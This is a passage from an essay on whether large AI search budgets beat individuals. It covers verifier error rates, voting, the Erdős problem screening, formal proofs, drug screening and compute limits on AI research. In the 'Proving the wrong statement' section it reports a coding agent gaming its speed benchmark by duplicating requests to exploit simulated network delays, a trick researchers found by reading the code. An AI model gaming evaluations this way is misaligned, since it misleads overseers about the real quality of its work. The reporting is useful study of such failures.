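Suppose each trial has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a right answer, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. In 10,000 trials, an organisation can expect one right answer, which the verifier has a 95% chance of accepting, and 9,999 wrong ones, of which it will accept about 100. Only about 0.94% of the accepted answers would be right. In a million trials, the verifier would accept about 95 right answers and 9,999 wrong ones, so the share would still be 0.94%.

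If the organisation has to submit one answer and picks it at random from those accepted, its chance of being right after n trials is

tp/s × (1 − (1 − s)^n), where s = tp + f(1 − p)

Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts the result of a single trial. The organisation has a 0.90% chance after 300 trials and a 0.94% chance after 10,000, so the last 9,700 trials add only 0.04 percentage points.

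If the verifier instead accepts only one wrong answer in a million, the same 10,000 trials produce on average 0.95 accepted right answers and 0.01 accepted wrong ones, so 99% of accepted answers are right. The organisation's chance of submitting a right answer rises to 61%, close to the 63% it would have with a perfect verifier.

Even this verifier fails on a hard enough problem, as the shares of accepted answers that are right show:

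| Success rate per trial | 1% of wrong answers accepted | One wrong answer in a million accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.94% |

For at least half of the accepted answers to be right, the verifier's false-positive rate must be no higher than about the success rate. Someone who runs 10,000 trials gains most on problems with success rates far below 1 in 10, and so needs a verifier with a similarly low false-positive rate. An individual who runs ten trials mostly solves problems easy enough that a 1% false-positive rate does little harm. A mediocre verifier can therefore cancel much of the advantage of a large budget while hardly affecting someone with a small one.

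Such a verifier is still useful as a filter, because it leaves an expert about 101 answers to read instead of 10,000. But if the organisation doubles its trials, the expert has to read twice as many answers.

Several verifiers can do much better than one if their mistakes are independent. Suppose three verifiers each accept 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, and the organisation keeps only the answers that all three accept. If 1 in 10,000 answers is right, nearly 99% of those it keeps will be right, but it will lose 14% of the right answers. But real verifiers tend to share mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

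### When more samples make the choice worse

When a model's most common answer is wrong, adding votes can make the final choice more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, while its other answers are all different. A vote among 100 answers is right about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is right less than 0.01% of the time. Yet coverage, the chance that at least one answer is right, passes 97% after ten trials.

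Bay and Yearick prove that as the number of answers grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. When they tested a small model on MATH-500 with 256 answers per problem, coverage (the share of problems with at least one right answer) reached 88%, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 answers. The gap was smaller for a larger model on GSM8K, where voting accuracy reached 87% and coverage reached 100%.

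One strength of voting is that it can pick the right answer even when most of the model's answers are wrong, because the wrong answers often differ from one another and split the vote. On the MATH-500 test, the model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but voting got 45% right.

When a learned score picks the answer, generating more answers also soon stops helping much. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) used 185 collections of scored answers to measure how accuracy changes with the number of answers when a system submits the one with the highest score. On the median curve, ten answers came within about three percentage points of the best accuracy reached with any number, and an individual can easily generate ten.

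Finding out exactly where a curve levels off takes far more computing. Sarkar and Baichoo calculate that a standard method needs 192,000 answers to measure the whole curve to within about three points, for 100 questions and every budget from 1 to 64 answers. Their own method needed 79,133 in a new test. A developer can make this measurement more easily than an individual, but may learn from it that it should generate fewer samples.

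### Combining weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, a system that combines 33 verifiers (scoring models and judges). A simple average works badly because the verifiers differ greatly in quality, so Weaver gives more weight to those it estimates to be accurate.

Weaver estimates the verifiers' accuracy mostly without knowing the right answers. It first turns each verifier's score into a vote for or against the answer. Two accurate verifiers should agree more often than chance would predict, and the pattern of agreement across all pairs indicates how accurate each one is. The method assumes that verifiers make mistakes independently of one another, both when the answer is right and when it is wrong. It also uses known right answers for 1% of the questions to estimate how common right answers are.

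Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on 100 answers by Llama 3.3 70B to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions:

| How the system chose an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Simple average of ten leading scoring models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver used individually weak models to close nearly four-fifths of the gap between voting and a perfect verifier. This shows that the same samples can still yield more correct answers after voting stops improving.

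The method had trouble on a set of very hard competition problems, where few candidates were right. The formula predicts this, since the same false-positive rate does more damage when right answers are rare. Iyengar also got mixed results when he used Weaver's published scores on a different set of answers. Choosing the answer with the highest score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, depending on the number of candidates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave only about 43%, which was worse than using a single judge.

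Adding more judges does not always help either. Iyengar proves that a majority vote among several judges increases the share of accepted answers that are right only if it raises the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, and final accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and improved accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.

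### Generating or checking?

Checking uses computing that could have gone into more trials. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite work in which systems needed 10 to 128 times as much computing per question before checking beat a simple vote. They trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing needed for checking by up to 99.97%. An individual could run a verifier of that size.

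SPLIT, Iyengar's method for dividing a budget, starts with a trial run on problems with known answers, usually with 8 to 64 attempts at each. From these it estimates how often the model succeeds, how often the verifier errs and how strongly errors are correlated. It then picks, from all possible divisions, the one with the highest predicted accuracy.

On new problems, SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division of the budget in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tried lost 2.5 points or more on at least one benchmark. Spending nearly the whole budget on new answers was almost ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA, where more judge calls were worthwhile. Using nine judge calls per answer was never the best choice.

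How strict the verifier should be also depends on the number of trials. In a test on software repairs, an agent with one attempt per problem fixed 32.5% of them. Submitting that attempt only if a model judge approved it lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good repairs and the agent had no second attempt. A lenient standard worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more. An organisation that can run many trials can therefore use a stricter verifier than an individual can, even though it rejects more right answers, and this makes up for part of the harm from false positives.

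SPLIT needs problems with known answers, and unsolved research problems have none. A developer could calibrate it on solved problems instead, but those are probably easier, and the verifier may make different mistakes on them.

### Screening 700 Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how mathematicians at Google DeepMind and several universities encountered these limits. They ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language, and its built-in verifier, also a model, judges them. The team had too few experts to read 700 answers, so it relied on this verifier to shorten the list.

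| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that the AI verifier judged possibly right | 212 |
| Candidates after a quick human reading | 27 |
| Right answers to the problem Erdős intended | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions | 4 |

The team eventually gave a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 answers that the verifier had passed. Of those 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed, which is more than two-thirds. The other 63 were technically right, but 50 of them solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not meant, often a trivial one. Only 13 answers, or 6.5% of the 200, correctly solved the problem he had meant.

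Human checking was not exact either. Five mathematicians read the original answer to problem 1051, and four accepted it. The fifth objected that the model had described an important step as standard without proving it. The five still disagreed after discussing it, and the team used a different answer in the paper.

Surprisingly, the team spent longest on finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem, not on checking its logic. The agent ran for a week in December 2025, and the count of new solutions was still falling in February 2026. At one point the team had counted nine. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, quotes an intermediate count of five. The final count was four, and the team's experts considered none of them worth a research paper on its own.

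*From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate. Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 were open. But the study gives a rare count of how much experts had to read for each useful result. They had to go through 212 answers to find four new solutions, or 53 answers per solution.

Better models have since reduced this burden. For the third round of First Proof, in October 2026, thirty experts graded five AI systems on ten unpublished research problems. A single call per problem to GPT-6 Astra produced seven passing proofs and cost $36 in total. The academic system ProofCouncil produced nine for $1,888. Referees could give negative marks to wrong proofs, while a blank answer scored zero, so a system could score higher by submitting nothing than by making referees read a wrong proof.

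When seven in ten answers are right, an expert reads about 1.4 proofs for each right one. A better model therefore saves expert time by raising the success rate, whereas a larger budget with an imperfect verifier uses more of it. The comparison is limited because the First Proof organisers chose problems they had already solved, while the Erdős problems were listed as having no known solution.

### Scarce reviewers

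Journals face a similar problem on a larger scale. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites figures from the publisher Elsevier, which received 3.5 million article submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025. In data from a major submission system, researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024.

Reviewers may have too much to read, but in Achim's economic model a second problem arises even if the number of researchers submitting work stays the same. Researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only its scope, meaning how ambitious and elaborate it is. When elaborate work becomes easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones more easily, so the editor can rely less on scope to decide what deserves a careful review.

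AI makes elaborate work easier to produce, which weakens it as a signal of a researcher's strength. To keep telling strong researchers from weak ones, the editor has to demand still more elaborate work from the strong, which reviewers must then spend time checking. The editor also gives weak work more attention than it deserves, so that weak researchers have less reason to imitate strong ones. Both measures reduce the knowledge gained per hour of reviewing.

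Reviewers in the model volunteer more time when they expect it to contribute more to science. As their time contributes less, they volunteer less of it, which reduces verified knowledge further. If the total burden on reviewers rises with the square of the hours they supply, those hours are proportional to the square root of verified knowledge. A 19% drop in verified knowledge then goes with a 10% drop in reviewing time.

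Achim proves that once research is easy enough to produce, making it easier cannot increase verified knowledge or reviewing time, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Both fall if it is still worth distinguishing strong work from weak. Otherwise, they may level off.

This result is theoretical and assumes that AI makes research easier to produce but not to review. In the model, if the editor could see quality directly, making research easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge. Better checking technology and more informative early screening also help. A large developer can pay experts to review its own results instead of relying on volunteers, so it may escape the shortage. But it still has to hire from the small group of people who understand a specialised problem, which may leave fewer of them for everyone else.

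### Filters and formal proofs

A developer can reply that these limits apply only to weak checking. Cheap filters can remove most bad candidates, and a proof checker can then examine the rest. In the example with 10,000 trials, the filter with a 1% false-positive rate leaves about 101 candidates. At Binder's average of $940 for translating a proof into Lean, processing all 10,000 candidates would cost roughly $9.4 million, compared with about $95,000 for the survivors. The true costs could be higher, because an agent may spend longer on a wrong proof, which it can never finish.

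*The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes using staged filters to design a consensus protocol, a set of rules that lets several computers agree on the order of commands even if some of them crash. A shortcut that makes such a protocol faster can let two computers give contradictory answers in rare cases that tests may never trigger.

Their search system, AI-GREEMENT, gave a coding agent 20 rounds to find a faster protocol. It checked candidates in stages:

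1. The agent studied a proposed design and estimated its benefits. It rejected ten proposals before writing a full version.
2. It wrote programs for the other ten and measured their speed.
3. It crashed computers on purpose to see whether the fast candidates recovered. The winning design passed all 27 of these tests.
4. It wrote a proof in Lean that the final version always gives consistent answers.

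The winning protocol cut average delays by 12% compared with the best alternative when half of the commands changed data, and by 33% when only 5% did. The process took about 24 hours and would have cost $199 at public prices. Writing and checking the formal proof used 91% of the tokens. If the agent had written and checked a proof for all ten programs, using the same number of tokens for each, the project would have used about nine times as many tokens. Many individuals could afford $199, but fewer could have afforded the project without filtering.

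Formal checking in Lean also caught errors that expert reviewers had missed. While preparing the project's Lean library, the system found four previously unreported flaws in two published protocols. In one case, a user could read a new value and then, on a second reading, find that it did not exist.

The range of mathematics that Lean can handle has also grown quickly. Feng and colleagues objected in early 2026 that Lean contained only a tiny part of the research literature, which limited what a model could prove with it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that by August, all ten of OpenAI's summer results came with Lean proofs. Anthropic's Claude has since translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days, with only occasional human direction. These results weaken the argument that formal proof is too laborious for serious mathematics.

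### Proving the wrong statement

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended, so people still have to. In the AI-GREEMENT project, Lean checked a mathematical model of the protocol, but Burgelin and colleagues had to compare that model with the actual program themselves. The proof also covered only consistency, not whether every request would eventually get an answer.

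The speed tests also had a gap, because they simulated random network delays separately for each message. The agent exploited this by sending every request twice over two connections and using whichever arrived first. This made the protocol look faster, but the trick would rarely work on a real network. Telling the agent about a separate, hidden set of tests discouraged it from tailoring its code to known cases but did not stop such tricks. The researchers found this one by reading the code and removed it.

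Faulty statements are common in mathematics too. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems with statements in Lean, had to drop a version of Vaught's conjecture. The conjecture is that the number of certain mathematical structures cannot be an infinity strictly between two particular sizes. The continuum hypothesis, which can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics, is that no such infinity exists. Anyone allowed to assume the hypothesis can therefore prove the conjecture as worded without learning anything about the structures.

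Running more trials does not reduce this risk. Suppose a model exploits a loophole in a formal statement once in 100 trials and finds a real solution once in 10,000. About 99% of the proofs that pass the checker will then exploit the loophole, however many trials the organisation runs. The checker is working correctly, because those proofs are valid for the statement as written. A large search is also more likely than a small one to find a loophole that is hard to spot.

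Sometimes the person who posed the problem misstated it. Aletheia solved Erdős problem 75 as stated on the website, which had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then told the team that Erdős's wording did not express the question he had in mind, an error that no proof checker could have detected.

Formal proof nevertheless lets experts read the statement once and leave the computer to check any number of proofs. Without it, they may need to read every candidate that passes the filters. Formal proof helps most when a developer puts 10,000 agents on one famous problem with a short and well-studied statement. A developer that tries thousands of less familiar problems has to check the statement of each one that its agents solve. In the Erdős study, where Aletheia had not received the website's definitions, about four-fifths of the technically right answers failed that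 check.

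## When each trial needs an experiment, new data or time

A computer can check a proof, but finding out whether a drug works takes patients, doctors and years of waiting. When every trial needs an experiment like that, a large computing budget still lets a developer generate more proposals, but it hardly increases how many the developer can test. The number of tests then limits the search, which is why Yang and Cao measure search budgets by the number of evaluations.

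### Cheap proposals and expensive tests

Amdahl's law also applies to money. Suppose a company spends $10 million on generating candidate materials and $90 million on making and testing them. If AI makes generation a hundred times cheaper, that part of the bill falls to $100,000, but making and testing the materials still costs $90 million. The total falls by only about a tenth, to $90.1 million. If the company spends the savings on more trials, it can run only 11% more of them.

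The company can save more by generating extra candidates and testing only the most promising. For the original $10 million, it can generate a hundred times as many and rank them by computer. If the ranking is good enough to halve the number of tests needed, the total falls to $55 million. That saving depends entirely on how well the computer predicts laboratory results. If the ranking is no better than chance, testing half as many candidates will produce about half as many successes.

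Waiting is harder to avoid. Ten six-month experiments that build on one another take five years, however many laboratories work side by side.

Money shortens some experiments. If a clinical trial has to observe 300 heart attacks, and a tenth of the patients have one each year, it will take more than three years with 1,000 patients and about one year with 3,000. But researchers can't learn within a year what a drug does to people who have taken it for five years, however many patients they enroll.

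Some trials also need data that nobody has yet. The rule that a 95% chance of success takes about 3/p trials also applies to detecting side effects. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, about 30,000 people have to take it for there to be a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A computer can't produce those observations unless somebody already understands the harm well enough to simulate it. In mathematics, by contrast, a model can generate as many new problems and checked proofs as its developer will pay for.

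### Sixty years of screening

Drug companies have used something like brute-force search for decades. They test very large libraries of molecules against a protein involved in a disease, then test the best ones in animals and later in people.

The early steps of drug discovery became much faster and cheaper. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that one chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year after the 1980s and 1990s as before. The cost of testing a library of molecules against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. DNA sequencing, which helps researchers find proteins for drugs to target, became more than a billion times faster.

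Yet new drugs became much more expensive to develop. Jack Scannell and three colleagues showed in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Research spending per new drug therefore rose about a hundredfold over those sixty years. They called the trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

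A fall that large probably has several causes. One common explanation is that researchers found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley are sceptical, partly because people who say this seldom define "easy" except by pointing to the rising cost. Another is that new drugs are less valuable because they have to beat the good ones already on the market. Scannell and Bosley's own explanation is that the industry got much better at testing many candidates, but perhaps slightly worse at choosing tests that predict what happens in patients.

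### How a better test can beat a bigger library

Their model shows why a small loss of that kind could matter so much. In its simplest form it has five parts:

1. Each candidate has a score Y on a test the company can afford, such as how tightly it binds to a protein. It also has a score R for how well it would do in patients, which the company can't see yet. Both scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
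2. The correlation ρ between Y and R is the test's predictive validity. At 1, the test ranks candidates exactly as patients would. At 0, it says nothing about patients.
3. The company develops every candidate that scores above a threshold on Y. If only the top thousandth pass, it has to screen 1,000 candidates for each one it develops, so a stricter threshold requires more screening.
4. A candidate is truly good if R is above a second threshold, which sets how rare good drugs are.
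5. The result is the share of developed candidates that are truly good:

share good = P(Y and R both above their thresholds) / P(Y above its threshold)

This is the share of accepted answers that are correct, as in the earlier calculation with false positives, except that the verifier now gives each answer a score and the company chooses the minimum score for acceptance.

Suppose one candidate in 100 is truly good. The model then gives these shares:

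| Predictive validity (ρ) | 1,000 screened per candidate developed | 10,000 screened per candidate developed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% |

A company with a test at 0.4 can raise its success rate from 14% to 21% by screening ten times as many molecules, or to 23% by finding a test at 0.5 and screening the same number as before. With a very poor test, screening ten times as many molecules barely raises the success rate.

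A candidate's expected score in patients is only ρ times its score on the test, where ρ is the correlation between the two. Candidates in the top thousandth average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on the test, and those in the top ten-thousandth average 3.96. At a correlation of 0.4, their expected scores in patients are 1.35 and 1.58, so testing ten times as many candidates gains 0.24. Raising the correlation to 0.5 increases the expected score of the top thousandth from 1.35 to 1.68. A very high score on a weak test mostly reflects things the test measures that don't help patients.

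Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern across much of the range they examined. A change of 0.1 in the correlation often mattered more than a tenfold change in screening, and sometimes offset a hundredfold change. They suspect that many people in drug research would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as noise, while everyone would notice if screening became ten times cheaper.

Brute force works in this model if the test is accurate and good candidates are very rare. If one candidate in 100,000 is good and the test is perfect, 1% of the candidates in the top thousandth are good, while all of those in the top hundred-thousandth are. Mathematics with a proof checker is close to this case, but much of drug discovery is far from it.

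One good test works better than several mediocre ones. Scannell and Bosley compared sequences of tests in which a tenth of all candidates pass each test and a tenth are good. One test with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 candidates for each good one it finds, while two tests at 0.7 need 33 and three at 0.6 need 70. Fewer of the candidates that pass the single test are bad, too. Adding a second test can make the selection worse if it mostly repeats the first and is a poor guide to results in patients.

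### Why the good tests ran out

Scannell and Bosley suggest that tests get worse, even in an industry that spends so much on them, because good tests become redundant. A test that predicts human results well soon leads to a good treatment, and researchers move on to another disease. The diseases that remain are the ones whose tests predict badly, and researchers keep using those tests because they have nothing better.

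Some history fits this idea. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers tested relatively few substances but often tested them directly in patients, which is about as predictive as a test can be. Drug approvals also rose from about 2012, which Scannell and Bosley attribute to better tests for certain cancers and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes.

The idea is hard to confirm because hardly anyone can measure predictive validity, which requires many candidates that have gone through both the cheap test and human trials. The standard error of an estimated correlation is about (1 − ρ²)/√n, where n is the number of candidates. To tell a correlation of 0.4 from one of 0.5 with reasonable confidence, a company would need human results for about 280 drugs aimed at the same disease, far more than most diseases have. The drugs that reached patients are also unusual because they all did well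 on earlier tests. Scannell and Bosley admit that any estimate will be an educated guess at best.

A developer that trains an AI model to predict human outcomes faces the same shortage. Doctors can observe the effects in people of only about a thousand approved drugs, and a larger computing budget doesn't add any. The developer can train on millions of laboratory measurements instead, but its model may become extremely good at predicting laboratory results without getting any better at predicting patient outcomes.

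### Rentosertib

For example, these limits affect rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Choosing the protein and designing the molecule | About 18 months, ending in early 2021 |
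| Animal studies and early clinical trials | 2021 to 2025 |
| First patient in the final-stage clinical trial | 9 September 2026 |
| Approval, if the trial goes well | 2029 or 2030 |

The last two rows come from the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), in which the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years. That would make the whole path between ten and eleven years long. If a swarm of agents had done the 18 months of design work in a day, the path would be about a seventh shorter.

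The evidence from patients is promising but limited. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial with 71 patients. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. More computing can't make up for having so few patients, so the company has to run a trial with several hundred.

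Results for other AI-discovered drugs fit the screening model fairly well. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80% to 90% of these molecules succeeded in first-phase trials, which mainly test safety, a better rate than the industry's usual one. In second-phase trials, which test whether the drug helps, about 40% succeeded, roughly the usual rate. The sample was small and is now two years old, but the results are what one would expect if AI had become good at designing molecules with drug-like properties but not yet at predicting which biological mechanism matters in a disease.

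### AI research as an intermediate case

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and medicine in what each trial requires. An experiment usually involves training or changing a model and measuring the effect. It doesn't require recruiting patients, but it can occupy expensive chips for days or weeks. Agents can write the code for many more experiments than a developer has chips to run.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) calls computing "another gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing by then, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the agents.

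That month, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and the computing it gave to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, which suggests that chips are scarce and that researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting.

The agents are improving quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's November estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the rise may not reflect better ability, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rate also ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing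 the code that runs finished models for users.

Amdahl's law limits how much AI agents can speed up research. If half of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments, and agents do the other half ten times as fast, the whole project finishes only about 1.8 times as fast.

Developers' accounts of the overall effect differ. Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, although agents were automating parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company attributed the model's unusually high score to more computing and organisational investment.

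Seven weeks after the first Gemini 4 release, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. He told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 models, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four of them in five weeks. The two statements may be compatible, since the interview came later and a company can release models more often without its research speeding up overall. But an interview about a successful product is weaker evidence than a safety report.

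The best outside evidence suggests that progress has accelerated, at least at Anthropic. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

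That counts against the view that a shortage of chips already cancels what agents contribute. It's hard to say how strongly, because the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on which benchmarks are used, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the most informative evidence from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this removal.

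### Can researchers replace computing?

Whether scarce chips will hold back a growing army of agents depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how easily one input can replace another. Let C be computing for experiments and L be research labour, including that of agents, both measured relative to today. If the two matter equally at present, a standard formula for progress is

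progress = (½C^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose agents multiply research labour by a hundred while the number of chips stays the same. If σ is 2.6, research goes about 36 times as fast, because researchers can find ways to manage with fewer experiments. If σ is 0.5, it goes less than twice as fast, no matter how many more agents the company adds. As σ approaches zero, the extra labour contributes nothing.

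Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on four AI developers between 2014 and 2024. They got about 2.6 when they counted all research computing alike, and about zero when they counted how many experiments on the scale of the largest current models that computing could run. These estimates imply opposite futures, and which one is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Ten years of data on four companies isn't enough to decide between them.

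In a survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. So the researchers valued a given share of their computing somewhat more than the same share of their staff, although the question was hypothetical.

Computing power doesn't help much if the ideas being tested are poor. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published. The models had never seen the published technique, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in chip time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. This is an early result on a single invention, but in this case the models seem to have lacked a good idea.

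### Getting by with fewer experiments

A defender of large computing budgets can reply that AI will reduce the number of experiments anyone needs. Measured results support this reply, and so does the screening model, in which better prediction was worth more than extra screening.

In 2025, the company Chai Discovery used its AI model Chai-2 to design antibodies against 52 target proteins. It tested at most 20 designs for each target in the laboratory. About 16% of the designs bound to their target, compared with less than 0.1% for earlier computational methods. At those rates, finding one antibody that binds takes about six tests on average instead of more than a thousand.

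As usual, some targets were much harder than others. If every design had the average 16% chance of success, 20 designs would produce at least one success on 97% of targets, but Chai-2 succeeded on only half of them. Binding is also only the first test in developing a treatment, and it may be a poor predictor of the effect in patients. Even so, a small university group can run a search that needs 20 laboratory tests, but usually not one that needs thousands.

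Automated laboratories make each experiment cheaper and quicker without necessarily reducing the number needed. In a project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026, GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested them. Over six rounds they tried more than 36,000 mixtures, more than any chemist could test by hand, and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result. This worked because each test was small and the robots could measure the result directly.

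Simulation can replace some experiments, but simulators differ in how well they predict real results, and running one a billion times won't make it more accurate. A long search may even exploit a simulator's flaws, as the agent in the AI-GREEMENT project did with unrealistic network delays. This may be a minor problem where engineers understand the physics well, as with airflow over a car, but nobody has a comparable simulator for a human body.

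The choice of search method also matters more when experiments are expensive. Methods that do worse at first sometimes give better results in the end, as in Yang and Cao's software tests, so the best method over 500 evaluations may be the wrong one for a laboratory that can afford only 50.

### Who gains when experiments are expensive

Expensive experiments slow everyone down, but they can widen an organisation's advantage at the same time. Take an individual with $10,000 and an organisation with $100 million:

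| Cost of one trial | Individual's trials | Organisation's trials |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| $1,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| $1 million | 0 | 100 |

At a dollar per trial, both the organisation and the individual can search widely. At a million dollars per trial, the organisation has a good chance only on problems with a success rate of at least about 1 in 100, so it can solve far fewer problems, but the individual can't run even one trial. This comes close to the strict reach version of the claim, in which the individual's chance is zero. The organisation needs money for laboratories, permission to treat patients, or enough chips for a large training run, but it doesn't need a better model or a cleverer search. A developer with a big computing budget and none of these is in much the same position as the individual until it hires someone or buys a company that has them.

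Experiments also produce data that others can't get. A company that has run 100 failed trials can use the results, which it may never publish, to choose its next candidates better. A small improvement in prediction can help as much as screening ten times as many candidates, so this private data may be a more lasting advantage than computing power.

One way individuals can still find new treatments is what Scannell and Bosley call "field discovery", in which practising doctors notice that an existing drug helps with a condition it wasn't developed for. They consider this a major source of new treatments even in modern times. A doctor sees very few drugs and patients compared with what a company can screen, but observes the outcome that matters in people already taking the drug for another reason.

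## Who chooses the problem and what counts as solving it

A doctor who notices that a drug helps with an unrelated condition has answered a question nobody asked. A computer search needs a stated question, and how much of the work that leaves for the search depends on the task:

| Task | What people can state at the start | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| Settling a conjecture | The complete question | A proof checker |
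| Building a new theory | A feeling that existing ideas don't fit | Whether other researchers find it useful, perhaps years later |
| Making a product for an unusual need | An incomplete description | The user, after trying it |
| Designing a policy | A complaint that people describe differently | People who disagree about what would be better |

Large searches have done best on conjectures. Some critics of the claim deny that organisations would out-solve individuals on the other tasks. Others accept that organisations solve more problems, but say this is the wrong thing to measure.

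### When the question is the hard part

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes what he considers his second-best theorem from his time as a research mathematician. The statement was easy to write down, and the proof took only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Nobody could have started searching for the proof before he had done that.

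But he later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture in his field. A developer that worked directly on the conjecture might have come up with the same definition, so a search for solutions can sometimes also produce theory.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) is often much harder in his work than proving them. Merely producing questions is trivial. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) points out that a computer could list every mathematical statement in alphabetical order and call each one a conjecture. A larger budget would make the list longer, but somebody would still have to pick out the few statements worth proving.

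### Can AI find the questions?

In March 2026, *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* reported "still little evidence" that AI could pose interesting questions and definitions of its own. The system it describes rediscovered homology, a way of counting the holes in a shape, but its designers already knew what they hoped it would find.

*Cette IA fouille des milliers d'articles pour trouver et résoudre des problèmes* (Adrien, 2026) describes FAR, a system that doesn't need a specific problem to start from. It searched thousands of mathematics papers and produced 77 results promising enough for experts to examine. *PatternMiner* (2026) describes an agent that generates examples, trains small models on them and studies how those models work to find patterns. It turns the patterns into conjectures and searches for counterexamples. The system also settled two conjectures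 that mathematicians had already published.

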